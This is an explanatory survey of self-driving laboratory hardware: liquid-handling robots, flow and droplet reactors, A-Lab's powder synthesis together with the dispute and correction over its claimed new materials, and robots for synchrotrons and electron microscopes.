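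Pipettes often dispense consistently too little of a thick liquid, because some of it stays in the tip. In *Development and evaluation of the automated multipurpose molecular testing system PCRpack*, volumes of two viscous liquids pipetted by hand missed their targets by about 6%, while the machine stayed within 3%. But the machine's sample volumes varied more, with a coefficient of variation of 4.5% against 1.2% by hand, possibly because it reused a tip that still held some liquid.

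Poor or drifted calibration is the hardest fault to detect, because it affects every well alike and the replicates still agree. With its first settings, RAINBOT dispensed 8% to 59% too much liquid. Weighing the dispensed liquid can reveal the error, since a microlitre of water weighs about a milligram. Controls on the plate may not reveal it if the same faulty pipette prepared them.

### Cheap machines and industrial workstations

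The prices below come from Ayeche and colleagues, who also measured RAINBOT's errors. The error figures for the two Opentrons machines are the maker's specifications. The Tecan figures, cited in the PCRpack paper, come from tests with salt solution after users had tuned the machine.

| Machine | Price | Volume | Systematic error | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAINBOT | $1,400 | 100 µL | +3.2% | 7.9% |
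| Opentrons OT-2 | about $20,000 with one pipette | 10 µL | ±2% | 1% |
| Opentrons Flex | from $26,400 | 10 µL | ±1% | 0.5% |
| Tecan Freedom EVO | at least $50,000 | 9 µL | 2.3% | 4.9% |

RAINBOT is clearly less precise, since its scatter is larger even at ten times the volume. At 1,000 µL its CV falls to 1.1%, which is good enough for many jobs. The difference between the Opentrons and Tecan figures is less informative, because one is the maker's specification and the other comes from a test by users.

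Homemade machines have been cheap for some time. *Principles of computer-controlled linear motion applied to an open-source affordable liquid handler* (Florian, Odziomek and colleagues, 2020) describes one that cost $1,500 to build. The prices of commercial machines have changed more. *Sidekick*, a paper on a 3D-printed dispenser, gave the OT-2's starting price as $5,000, but the base machine now costs $15,950.

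Speed depends heavily on the number of channels. Hamilton says its eight-channel STAR fills a 96-well plate with new tips in 5 minutes 20 seconds, which is no faster than an eight-channel OT-2, though the jobs may differ. The STAR's channels move independently, so they can collect samples from tubes that are not in a neat row. Industrial machines also offer more channels, larger heads and better detection of clots and missing liquid. These features matter most when the machine has to run unattended overnight.

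RAINBOT runs at about a quarter of the OT-2's speed. Fourteen of them would cost about as much as one OT-2 and could, in principle, do three and a half times as much pipetting, but someone would have to calibrate and repair fourteen machines. Ayeche and colleagues used an OT-2 for their main experiments to finish within two days.

### What plates suit

Plates work best when all the ingredients dissolve, the reaction finishes within hours and a plate reader can measure the result in the well. Enzyme tests and many drug screens meet these conditions. Longer experiments are possible, but evaporation becomes harder to control.

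Powders do not flow through a pipette tip, and they clump and stick, so a machine has to weigh them or a person has to dissolve them first. Reactions that air or moisture would ruin are difficult to run in open wells. Putting the liquid handler in a box of inert gas helps, but makes loading and repairs slower. Tissue is hard to handle because pieces differ in size and shape, clog tips and may need cutting or turning. Large volumes don't fit, since a typical well in a 96-well plate holds only a few hundred microlitres.

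Even a reaction that fits may behave differently in a small well. The cheapest recipe that Smith and colleagues found made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in 2-millilitre tubes but only 0.29 in a 384-well plate, although the reaction volume was 20 µL in both. They suggest that the tubes yielded more because they exposed more of the liquid's surface to oxygen. The team had to test the best recipes in tubes by hand.

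## Running reactions in flow channels and droplets

Reagents can also react while they travel through a sealed tube, where, unlike in an open well, nothing evaporates and air can't reach the reagents. In a flow reactor, pumps replace pipettes, a junction or coil mixes the liquids, and a heated stretch of tube replaces the hotplate. A spectrometer shines light through a clear section near the end, so nobody has to carry a sample to an instrument.

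Software sets up a new experiment by changing the pump speeds and the temperature. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) points out that such a system can vary its conditions without being able to handle arbitrary laboratory objects. That ability isn't needed if the chemistry suits the channel.

### Inside a flow reactor

*Intelligent Flow Chemistry* (Alsaiari, 2025) describes a reactor at North Carolina State University that makes quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres wide whose size determines the colour they glow. Syringe pumps deliver cadmium, selenium and solvent. The selenium stream passes through a preheater, meets the cadmium and enters a 1,113 µL steel coil kept at well over 200 °C. The mixture then cools in half a metre of tubing before reaching a spectrometer, which takes a reading every three seconds.

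Narrow tubes make temperature easier to control because they have a lot of surface for their volume. The ratio of surface to volume is 4/*d* for a long tube of diameter *d* and 6/*d* for a sphere. Alsaiari's tube is 0.76 millimetres wide, so it has nearly 90 times as much surface per unit of volume as a round flask 10 centimetres across. Heat enters and leaves through the surface, so a cold mixture warms up quickly and a reaction that releases a lot of heat is less likely to run away.

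Mixing is less straightforward because liquid in a narrow tube flows smoothly, without the turbulence that would stir it, although molecules have only a short distance to diffuse. The liquid also moves faster in the middle than at the walls, so one experiment partly mixes with the next. Alsaiari's coil has tight turns and right-angle bends that make the liquid circulate across the tube as it moves along. In dye tests, nearly all the liquid spent about the same time in the coil.

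### What one condition costs

That time is the residence time, which is the reactor's volume divided by the flow rate:

τ = V / Q

A 100 µL reactor with liquid flowing at 50 µL a minute has a residence time of 2 minutes. If all the liquid moved at the same speed, 2 minutes would also be enough to flush out the previous mixture. Because of smearing, operators usually wait longer, until the output stops changing and the reactor is at steady state. If that takes three residence times, each condition takes 6 minutes and uses 300 µL of liquid.

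Halving the flow rate doubles the reaction time to 4 minutes and the wait to 12, but the condition still uses 300 µL because flushing takes three reactor volumes. Most of that liquid yields no useful measurement. A single channel also runs conditions one after another, whereas a microplate runs hundreds at once. The advantage of flow is its short cycle time, only about 6 minutes in the first example.

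### Using droplets as tiny flasks

Sending separate droplets through the tube, with gas or an immiscible liquid between them, wastes less reagent. A 10 µL droplet in the same 100 µL channel would use a thirtieth of the reagents. The channel can also hold several droplets at once. If one enters every 30 seconds and reacts for 2 minutes, the channel produces a result every 30 seconds, but the software must choose each recipe before it has the results of the previous four.

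Larger droplets, known as slugs, suit reactions that need more material to analyse. Wagner, Sagmeister and colleagues (2024), in *A Slug Flow Platform with Multiple Process Analytics Facilitates Flexible Reaction Optimization*, used them to save material while varying six conditions in one step of the synthesis of the antipsychotic drug olanzapine. In *Leveraging an intelligent slug flow platform for self-optimization of reaction systems*, a liquid handler prepares each 300 µL slug from a set of vials, so the software can try a different catalyst or solvent each time. The group's earlier version could not do this because fixed pumps supplied its ingredients.

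PoLARIS, another North Carolina State system, ran 120 droplet experiments in 12 hours. It makes nanoplatelets, crystal sheets billionths of a metre thick, from a lead-free family of materials called double perovskites. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, people chose the ingredients and set the goal of making the platelets glow as brightly as possible. The software varied the ingredient amounts, temperature and reaction time, and used each droplet's measurements to adjust the next recipes. The crystals contain up to six elements, so many of these choices interact.

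The results appeared in *Nature Communications* in May 2026. NC State reports that the platelets became brighter and calls the best ones "best-in-class", but its announcement includes no brightness figures. It compares the system only with human-led searches, which it says can take years. PoLARIS is good evidence that a droplet system can complete many cycles in a day, but the announcement is much weaker evidence that the software found a recipe a simpler search would have missed.

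### Many steps in one droplet

At the same university, Volk, Epps and colleagues (2023) used *AlphaFlow* to grow a shell of cadmium sulfide around quantum dots, one thin layer at a time. Each layer requires adding an ingredient, removing what is left over, washing the particles and then adding another ingredient, which is slow and repetitive in a flask.

AlphaFlow carries out all the reaction steps in one 10 µL droplet. Valves send the droplet down one of six separate side channels to collect a reagent, so it can pick up reagents in any order without them contaminating one another. The droplet then moves back and forth through the tube, which mixes it and takes it past a spectrometer each time. The particles stay in toluene, while the spent reagents are in formamide, which does not mix with toluene. A precisely timed burst of gas cuts off the formamide and sends it to waste.

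The machinery has to track the droplet to within about a millimetre. A small pressure difference between two side channels can push the droplet backwards quickly and break it up, so Volk and colleagues added a valve to equalise the pressure first. Fewer than 1% of injections failed, and the system ran for several days without human help.

Choosing among four liquids at each of 20 steps gives about a trillion possible sequences. Using 140 droplets and 920 injections, AlphaFlow found a repeating sequence of five injections instead of the usual seven. After six rounds, the particles' light absorption had shifted 26 nanometres further than with the conventional sequence, a sign of a thicker shell, and their glow was 450% stronger.

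Part of that advantage came from the age of the quantum-dot solution. In the main comparison, the team used a solution they had kept for weeks, and the conventional method stopped adding to the shell after three rounds. When Volk and colleagues used a solution less than two days old, neither method stalled, though the new sequence still produced a brighter glow. AlphaFlow had found a method that is less affected by the solution's age, which is useful but a smaller improvement than the headline figures suggest.

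AlphaFlow automated the handling during the experiment, but chemists still had to do most of the preparation by hand at the bench. One solvent needed 18 hours under vacuum. The sulfide solution made from it then needed two hours of stirring and another five of standing, and nobody could move the vial after loading it.

### Changing the flow without stopping

Another way to use the wasted liquid is to change the conditions continuously and measure throughout. If the pumps slow down gradually, each slice of liquid spends slightly longer in the reactor than the slice ahead of it, so a single run covers a range of reaction times. *Design of dynamic trajectories for efficient and data-rich exploration* (Florit, Nambiar and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for planning such runs, and *Dynamic flow experiments for Bayesian optimization of a single process objective* (Florit, Nandiwale and colleagues,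 2024) combines them with software that picks the conditions.

The difficulty is working out how long each slice has reacted. In Alsaiari's system, the pumps slow so that the residence time implied by their current speed is τ₀ + α*t*, where *t* is the time since the run began, τ₀ is 1 minute and α is 0.6. But the liquid now leaving the reactor entered when the flow was faster. Once the liquid from before the run has left, the true residence time is

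τ = (1 − e^(−α)) (t + τ₀/α)

After 10 minutes, the residence time calculated from the pump speed is 7 minutes, but the liquid leaving the reactor has reacted for only about 5.3 minutes. The liquid being measured at that moment left the reactor earlier, since it had to pass through the tubing to the spectrometer, and it reacted for about 4.65 minutes.

*Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025), by Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues, reports 15 runs, each with a different combination of temperatures and ingredients. Each run took 24 minutes and covered up to 16 reaction times, half a minute apart. Together, the runs took 6 hours and used 67 millilitres of liquid. Collecting the same data points at steady state would have taken about 74 hours and used more than a litre, which is 12.3 times as long and 15.6 times as much liquid.

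The team calculated the steady-state totals instead of running all those experiments, assuming a wait of four residence times for each. With a wait of three, as in the earlier example, the new method would still be about nine times faster. This comparison is the basis for the claim of "at least 10 times more data" in NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025).

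Each run varies only the reaction time, so 15 runs still test only 15 combinations of temperature and ingredients, however many data points they produce. If a chemist wanted just one reaction time for each combination, a varied run would save almost no time. Delgado-Licona and colleagues estimate that a single steady-state measurement at 4.65 minutes takes 18.6 minutes, compared with about 20 for the whole range. The method is most useful when reaction time has a large effect, as it does with quantum dots, which grow as they travel through the channel.

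Varied runs are also slightly less accurate than steady-state experiments. In 21 paired tests, the emission wavelength from a varied run typically differed from the steady-state value by 4.1 nanometres, while repeats of one steady-state experiment varied by 1.2 nanometres. The varied run gave the higher value in 17 pairs, and the average difference across all 21 was 2.6 nanometres in that direction. Taking more readings would not remove this consistent error, although the team could probably correct for it.

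The data were good enough to guide a search. The team set four target wavelengths and allowed the software ten steady-state experiments to reach each one. Its first attempts landed within 5 nanometres of every target, which supports NC State's claim of success "on the very first try" if success means only matching the colour. Getting a purer colour, with a narrower emission peak, took longer. For the 540-nanometre target, the peak was 41 nanometres wide on the first attempt and 31 on the eighth, which was also closer to the target wavelength.

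### Where channels struggle

Solids are the best-known problem. Quantum dots are small enough to stay suspended, but larger crystals settle, stick to the walls and eventually block the tube, which can end an unattended run. One remedy is to replace the tube with a series of small stirred tanks that keep the slurry moving. But stirring mixes old liquid with new, so changing conditions takes longer. In a single well-stirred tank, 5% of the old mixture remains after three residence times.

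Chemists can also choose solvents or reagents that keep the product dissolved. *Advances in solid handling for continuous flow synthesis of specialty chemicals* reviews such methods and offers solutions for different types of solid. It lists integrated solid-handling platforms and tools that predict clogging among the opportunities for future work. Slurries can therefore run in flow when someone has designed the process around a particular solid, but this is still far from a self-driving laboratory that can switch between solids by itself.

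Slow reactions are poorly suited to a single channel. A ten-hour reaction at steady state in the 100 µL reactor would take 30 hours per condition, while a microplate could run hundreds of conditions in ten hours. Heating helps if the chemicals can tolerate it. Reaction speed roughly doubles with every 10 °C, so heating the mixture by about 60 °C would cut the reaction time to ten minutes. Some pressurised reactors can heat solvents beyond their normal boiling points, but the heat may also speed up unwanted reactions. It would also kill cells and inactivate most enzymes.

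Work-up, the cleaning and separation between or after reactions, is harder to automate in a tube than the reactions themselves. AlphaFlow's separator removed liquid reliably for more than 50 steps in a row, but it works only with liquids that do not mix. Replacing a solvent with one that mixes with it usually means evaporating the first, or making the product solid and dissolving it again. The quantum-dot team took its finished product out of the line and washed it twice in a centrifuge before examining it with X-rays and an electron microscope.

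The most relevant test may also have to happen outside the automated loop. Clio, an automated system for mixing battery electrolytes, measured conductivity in a campaign of 42 experiments. Researchers then had to test the promising mixtures separately in battery cells, according to *AI for Science in Space*.

A channel built for one kind of chemistry may need new plumbing for another. Delgado-Licona and colleagues used a reactor with three sections heated to different temperatures when they checked their method on indium phosphide quantum dots. Small hardware details also limit which conditions can be tested. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an AI agent ran light-driven reactions on a flow system called RoboChem-Flex and raised the best yield from 30.0% to 58.8% over 23 valid experiments. The lamps had only five brightness settings, so the agent had to round each requested brightness to the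 nearest setting.

Modular equipment makes some of these changes easier. An earlier system, RoboChem, handled several types of light-driven reaction, including ones that attach fluorine-containing groups to molecules, according to *Homogeneous catalysis in continuous flow integrating photocatalysis, electrocatalysis, and automation technologies*. For syntheses with several steps, *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* describes flow modules arranged like spokes instead of in a fixed line, where every step has to follow the one before. With these designs, one machine can cover a family of reactions, but it still needs dissolved ingredients and a module built for each operation. Alsaiari concedes that self-driving laboratories remain slow to design and build because the field lacks standard modules.

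### Screening enzymes and cells

Biologists use much smaller droplets to test very large numbers of enzymes or cells. A chip breaks a watery mixture into droplets surrounded by oil, each with a volume measured in picolitres (trillionths of a litre). To screen enzyme variants, researchers put cells that each make a different variant into separate droplets, along with a chemical that glows when the enzyme acts on it. A laser scans each droplet as it passes, and an electric field pulls the bright ones into a separate channel. These droplets still contain the cells' DNA, which researchers can sequence to identify the variants.

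A realistic speed for such a sorter is 1,000 droplets a second, or 3.6 million an hour. If each droplet holds 10 picolitres, they contain only 36 µL in total, less than two wells of the protein-making plates that Smith and colleagues used. Not every droplet gives a useful test, because cells enter droplets at random and researchers dilute them so that two rarely share a droplet. With an average of one cell for every ten droplets, about 90% of the droplets are empty, 9% hold one cell and 0.5% hold more. That leaves roughly 326,000 single-cell tests an hour, enough to fill almost 850 plates of 384 wells.

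Sorting enzyme variants in droplets is usually high-throughput screening rather than a closed loop, since the sorter applies the same test to every droplet and researchers learn which variants passed only after sequencing. The enzyme's activity also has to produce a signal that stays inside the droplet, because a glowing product that leaks into the oil can make a poor variant look like a good one.

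## Making and identifying solid materials: Berkeley's A-Lab

Plates and channels work best with ingredients that dissolve, but many battery materials and ceramics start as dry powders, which chemists mix, grind and bake until they react. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, automates this work. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, report that it made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days. They had originally claimed 41 new materials, and most of the argument since then has been about how to tell what the lab had made.

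### Why powders are harder than liquids

Powders clump and stick, and they also differ in density, particle size, hardness and how easily they flow or pack down. A spoonful of tightly packed powder contains more material than a spoonful of loose powder, so a machine has to weigh each dose.

Getting powders to react is also harder. Dissolved molecules meet by drifting through the liquid, whereas atoms in a solid have to cross from one grain into another, which is slow even in a furnace. Chemists therefore grind the ingredients finely, heat them for hours, and often grind and heat them again. The heat also sinters the powder, fusing the grains into a lump that a machine has to break up before it can measure anything.

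Identifying what came out of the furnace can then be difficult, because a baked powder may contain the intended compound, leftover ingredients, glass and several unwanted compounds. In Smith and colleagues' protein experiments, the plate reader only had to measure how brightly a known protein glowed.

### Choosing targets and recipes

A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures and energies. A compound is calculated to be stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The team looked for compounds that the database marked as theoretical and that passed this test or missed it by less than 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, a small margin. They left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and compounds likely to react with air. From the remaining 146 candidates, they picked those whose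 ingredients were easy to get.

A-Lab's software based its first recipes on 33,343 published procedures. In an example from Szymanski and colleagues, the first recipe for MgNi(PO₃)₄, a phosphate of magnesium and nickel, used the most common source of each element: magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. The other recipes used ingredients from recipes for similar compounds, much as a chemist would. A separate model predicted a temperature for each recipe, and A-Lab averaged these temperatures so that all the recipes for one target could share a furnace.

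### Weighing, baking and grinding

People load the crucibles, vials, grinding balls and bottles of powder before a campaign. An automatic balance then weighs each ingredient into a vial, to within 0.2% according to *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a later A-Lab paper. The machinery adds enough ethanol to make a slurry, and a centrifugal mixer spins it with ten hard ceramic balls for nine minutes. A pipette moves the slurry to a crucible, where it dries. Using a slurry avoids some of the difficulty of moving a mixed powder.

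A robot arm on a four-metre rail loads the crucibles into one of four furnaces, each of which holds eight. The furnace heats slowly to 300 °C, then faster to its final temperature, where it stays for four hours. For a final temperature of 1,000 °C, heating and holding take about seven hours in total, not including cooling.

After the samples cool, a dispenser drops a larger ball into each crucible and a shaker pounds the sintered lump back into powder. Another arm tips the powder through a steel mesh onto a holder, flattens it with a plastic disc and loads it into an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan. A-Lab's three arms are specialised automation, with grippers designed for particular containers.

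The equipment was fairly reliable. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, A-Lab had an average error rate of about 3.9%, mostly from mechanical faults such as an arm failing to pick something up. A person then had to fix the affected station, but the other stations could keep running. Broken crucibles ruined about 0.5% of the samples. People also had to refill powders and clean the X-ray holders.

A-Lab ran 353 recipes in the 17 days, or about 21 a day. Berkeley Lab has claimed that A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human. At the pace of the 17-day run, a human would then finish one sample every two to five days, which seems slow for someone using a furnace that holds eight samples. The claim may refer to A-Lab's full capacity.

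### Reading an X-ray pattern

X-ray diffraction identifies crystals by the spacing of their atoms. The atoms lie in repeating layers, and each layer reflects a little of the X-ray beam. At most angles the reflections from different layers cancel out. They reinforce one another, producing a peak, when

λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, *d* is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains crystals facing in every direction, so a single scan can record peaks from many sets of layers. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacings, and their heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms. If the powder is a mixture, the patterns of its phases (the different crystalline substances in it) overlap.

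A-Lab analyses the pattern in two stages. A neural network, trained on simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds of the same elements, predicts which phases are present. Other software then performs a Rietveld refinement, calculating the pattern those phases should produce and adjusting their amounts, spacings and other properties until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target makes up more than half the sample, A-Lab counts the recipe as a success and stops looking for a better one.

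This method can identify only the structures that someone has given it. A good fit is also weak evidence if a different structure would fit equally well. Szymanski and colleagues trained the refinement software on only eight patterns from one compound, Li₂MnO₃, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. A-Lab then used it on targets containing up to six elements.

### Recovering from a failed recipe

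When the first recipes fail, an active-learning algorithm called ARROWS³ chooses the next ones. It is based on the assumption that solids usually react two at a time, where their grains touch. The A-Lab repeats the failed recipe at a lower temperature to find out which compounds form along the way. The algorithm then searches for ingredients that avoid intermediate compounds that leave too little energy to drive the final reaction.

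This worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a phosphate of calcium and iron. Four recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C, all four produced the same two phosphates, which would release only 8 meV per atom in forming the target. The algorithm tried two new combinations of ingredients. One of them formed a different intermediate at 900 °C, leaving 77 meV per atom to be released in forming the target. At 1,000 °C, the same combination gave a product that A-Lab measured as 75% target.

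Active learning found better recipes for nine targets, but recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 successes. Slow reactions were the main reason for failure, affecting 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab did not make. The researchers retried those 11 by regrinding the samples by hand or using a hotter furnace, and succeeded with two. Three other failures may have come from errors in the calculated energies, in which case those targets might not be stable.

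### The claim and its correction

The paper first appeared in November 2023 under a bolder title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The team wrote that for 52 of the 58 targets, they knew of no previously reported synthesis.

In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, but could not settle the other four from diffraction alone. They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

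| | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Successes | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |
| Days of operation | 17 | 17 |

The corrected paper's copy on PubMed Central, a public archive, still has the old figure of 41 novel compounds made by A-Lab in its one-sentence summary.

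### The case against the new materials

Two years before the correction, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had not made any new materials. They looked most closely at 36 products (not the same 36 as in the correction) that the A-Lab team then classed as full successes, including the two that people had finished by hand. They found at least one serious problem with 35 of them.

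In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted too badly to be useful as evidence, often because it missed strong peaks. In eight, the team had fitted the data with a structure other than the one they had predicted. Three of the compounds were already in the main database of known crystals. The most common problem, affecting 24 products, was that the team had no evidence that the atoms were in the predicted order.

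In Mg₃NiO₄, for example, the metal atoms sit at the corners and face centres of cubes, with oxygen between them. In the predicted compound, nickel occupies every corner and magnesium every face centre. In a disordered version, the two metals are scattered at random over these positions, with nickel in about a quarter of them. The disordered version is a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for decades.

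X-rays can distinguish the two. The cubes are 0.4203 nanometres wide and the X-rays have a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, so the formula gives θ = 10.6° for layers one cube apart. (Diffraction charts show twice this angle, about 21.1°.) But another layer of atoms lies halfway between each pair, and its reflections are exactly out of step with theirs. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average mix of metals, so the reflections cancel and no peak appears. In the ordered crystal, layers that are half nickel alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, so nickel scatters X-rays more strongly, the reflections don't cancel completely, and a peak appears.

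The pattern from A-Lab's sample has no peak at 21.1°. The other peaks suggest that the sample had the intended ingredients in the intended proportions, because the width of the cubes is about a quarter of the way from that of magnesium oxide (0.4214 nanometres) to that of nickel oxide (0.4172). The sample was therefore a known blend instead of the predicted compound.

A rough calculation suggests why. The team calculated that forming the ordered compound from the two oxides would release 11 meV per atom. Random mixing also lowers the free energy (the quantity that decides which form is stable at a given temperature). If blending the metals costs no energy, then at 1,000 °C the reduction is

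−½*kT*(¼ ln ¼ + ¾ ln ¾) ≈ 31 meV per atom

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and the half is there because only half the atoms are metals. In the furnace, then, the disordered version probably had the advantage. The Materials Project would not have shown this, because it contains only ordered structures and calculates their stability at absolute zero. A search for compounds missing from the catalogue of known crystals can therefore easily pick out ordered versions of known disordered materials.

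Ordinary X-ray diffraction could hardly have shown whether A-Lab had made some of the other targets. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons, so the ordered and disordered forms of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have almost identical diffraction patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain A-Lab's sample as a mixture of tin oxide and a known disordered compound related to the pigment Naples yellow.

### What survives on each side

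According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, conceded in a reply to the critic Robert Palgrave that "a human can perform a higher-quality" refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The corrected paper counts a target as made whether its atoms are ordered or partly disordered. By that standard, the Mg₃NiO₄ sample was a success, even though it was not a new material.

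The critics were right about novelty. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 44 of the 57 targets. The team lists only six of those 44 as failures, compared with nine of the 13 targets that had no earlier report. Leeman and colleagues considered the original evidence inadequate for the other four of those 13.

The claim that A-Lab can make compounds from unfamiliar recipes is better supported. CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound that needed a new intermediate, is the only one of the 36 products in which Leeman and colleagues recorded no error. Mineralogists reported it as a natural mineral after the A-Lab team submitted their paper but before it was published, so it was no longer new to science when the paper came out. But A-Lab had found a way to make it without a published recipe, which is good evidence that the closed loop can solve a real problem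 in synthesis.

It is harder to say how many of the other products were correctly identified. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs and did not claim their fits were definitive. The A-Lab team had the original data and could fit the patterns of the 36 confirmed successes satisfactorily only by including the target material. But many of those samples also contained prominent by-products, and people did the confirmation by hand after the 17-day run.

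The time experts spend checking patterns should count towards the time an experiment takes. If an expert can check three patterns a day, A-Lab's 21 samples a day would keep seven experts busy, and adding furnaces would only lengthen the queue of patterns to check. Leaving patterns unchecked is risky in a closed loop, because a false success ends the search for that target. A misidentified intermediate can also affect other targets, because A-Lab adds it to a shared list of reactions and may then skip recipes that would have worked.

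### Checks for a claimed new material

Most of these checks follow from Leeman and colleagues' advice. A reader can do several of them with only the published pattern and structure file.

1. Ask what "new" means. Absence from one database is not enough, especially if the database leaves out disordered materials.
2. Look for peaks that the calculated pattern misses, and for predicted peaks that are absent from the data.
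3. See whether the researchers tried to explain the pattern with known compounds, leftover ingredients and likely contaminants. If those fit equally well, there is no reason to infer a new material.
4. Compare the structure in the fit with the one in the claim. A refinement of a disordered structure can't prove that the atoms are ordered.
5. If the claim depends on order, look for the extra peaks or changes in height that order should produce. Neutron diffraction may help when the elements scatter X-rays almost equally.
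6. Look for a separate measurement of the elements present, preferably on a nearly pure sample. In a mixture, the average composition may not match that of any one compound. A-Lab's threshold of 50% purity is much lower than solid-state chemists normally accept.

### A-Lab in 2025 and 2026

Identification was still a weak point in 2025. *Automated Labs* (Dartsi, 2025), a set of slides from April, described A-Lab's automated characterisation as "still in progress". The plans included using AI to analyse both X-ray patterns and electron-microscope data, which can show the elements in each grain.

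Some of the newer work maps simple reactions instead of pursuing new compounds. In 2023, A-Lab had identified 88 reactions between pairs of substances as a by-product of its searches, often with only an upper limit on the temperature at which they began. *The Precursor Genome* is a dataset built from such pairs. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) covers the temperatures at which such pairs start to react. In that work, a program called Dara first searched two databases of known crystals for matching structures, and the researchers checked the starting powders with an electron microscope. Reactions with only two ingredients usually have fewer possible products to confuse with one another.

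Researchers have also used A-Lab to work on ion conductors, which could be useful in batteries. *Synthetic accessibility and sodium ion conductivity* (2025) describes heating samples for 12 hours instead of four, which gives slow reactions more time but lengthens every cycle. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) describes work to optimise a family of conductors called NASICONs. By then the furnace doors opened automatically to speed up cooling.

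The original A-Lab could not handle materials that react with air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a separate line, A-Lab GPSS, that makes lithium halides inside a sealed box filled with nitrogen. The line combines language-model agents with two robot arms that pass samples along a rail. It uses nickel crucibles because halides are less likely to react with them, and the arm needs a custom-made steel handle to put the rack in the furnace. The arms are the same model as two of those in the original A-Lab, but handling air-sensitive powders still required new equipment around them.

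## Automating synchrotrons and electron microscopes

A-Lab has its own X-ray machine, but many questions about materials require instruments too large or expensive for one research group to own.

A synchrotron is a ring, often hundreds of metres around, in which electrons travel at nearly the speed of light. Magnets bend the electrons' path, which makes them give off intense X-rays. The X-rays travel down beamlines, each with its own mirrors, sample stage and detector. Some beamlines measure how a sample scatters X-rays, which reveals how its atoms or nanoparticles are arranged. Others measure which X-ray energies the sample absorbs, which shows what elements it contains and their chemical state.

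A scanning transmission electron microscope sends a beam of electrons, sometimes narrower than an atom, through a very thin sample. It can record an image of the sample's structure fairly quickly, but it takes longer to record a spectrum, which can show the elements at one spot or how the material there responds to the beam.

The world has only a few dozen synchrotrons, and researchers usually apply months ahead for a few days of shifts. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* that setting up a basic self-steering experiment at a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State used to take about six hours. It typically needed three experts, in data collection, analysis and optimisation, whose schedules had to match. A complicated change could wait months for the next round of beamtime. Electron microscopes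 are more common, but the best ones need slow, expert tuning.

### Aligning the instrument and changing samples

Magnetic lenses blur an electron beam, so the sharpest microscopes have a corrector with many controls that affect one another. *Emittance Minimization for Aberration Correction II* (2024) describes software that tunes this corrector. A neural network estimates beam quality from a single image, and Bayesian optimisation uses the estimate to choose the next adjustment. On simulated and real microscopes, this produced a better beam than conventional methods, and did so faster. The software needs access to the corrector's controls. *Towards Self-Optimizing Electron Microscope* (2026), which describes a similar system, credits staff at the company CEOS with helping to connect the corrector.

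Changing samples is difficult at beamlines that use soft (low-energy) X-rays, because air absorbs these X-rays and the sample has to sit in a vacuum. *Automated end-station at the soft X-ray beamline* (Hiromori, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes how two robots change samples at NanoTerasu, a Japanese synchrotron. One robot takes a holder from a rack of five and puts it in an airlock. Pumps empty the airlock in about three minutes, and the second robot carries the holder to the stage. The holder's tapered base slides into a matching seat, so the robots don't have to align it. Over three trials, the holder's position varied by about 0.3 micrometres, much less than the beam's width of 5 to 8 micrometres.

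Loading and returning a holder takes about 20 minutes. In the main demonstration, the station recorded 242 spectra at 121 points on a nickel mesh in about 12 hours, so faster robots could have saved less than 3% of the time. For a five-minute measurement, the exchange would take 80% of the time. Automating the exchange means that nobody has to stay to change samples. Five samples like the mesh would occupy the station for two and a half days, if someone could set the measuring areas in advance or remotely. The demonstration was not autonomous, because the points lay on a preset grid.

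### Deciding where to measure next

gpCAM is a program that chooses measuring points for beamlines and other instruments. Its lead developer, Marcus Noack, helped to test the underlying method at the same Brookhaven beamline. Noack, Doerk and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Materials Discovery Driven by Gaussian Process Regression with Inhomogeneous Measurement Noise*, examined a film of polymer-coated gold rods on a glass plate measuring 50 by 60 millimetres. The speed at which they spread the film varied along one side, and the glass's attraction to water varied along the other, so each spot was in effect a different recipe. They wanted to know where the rods lined up in large, orderly patches.

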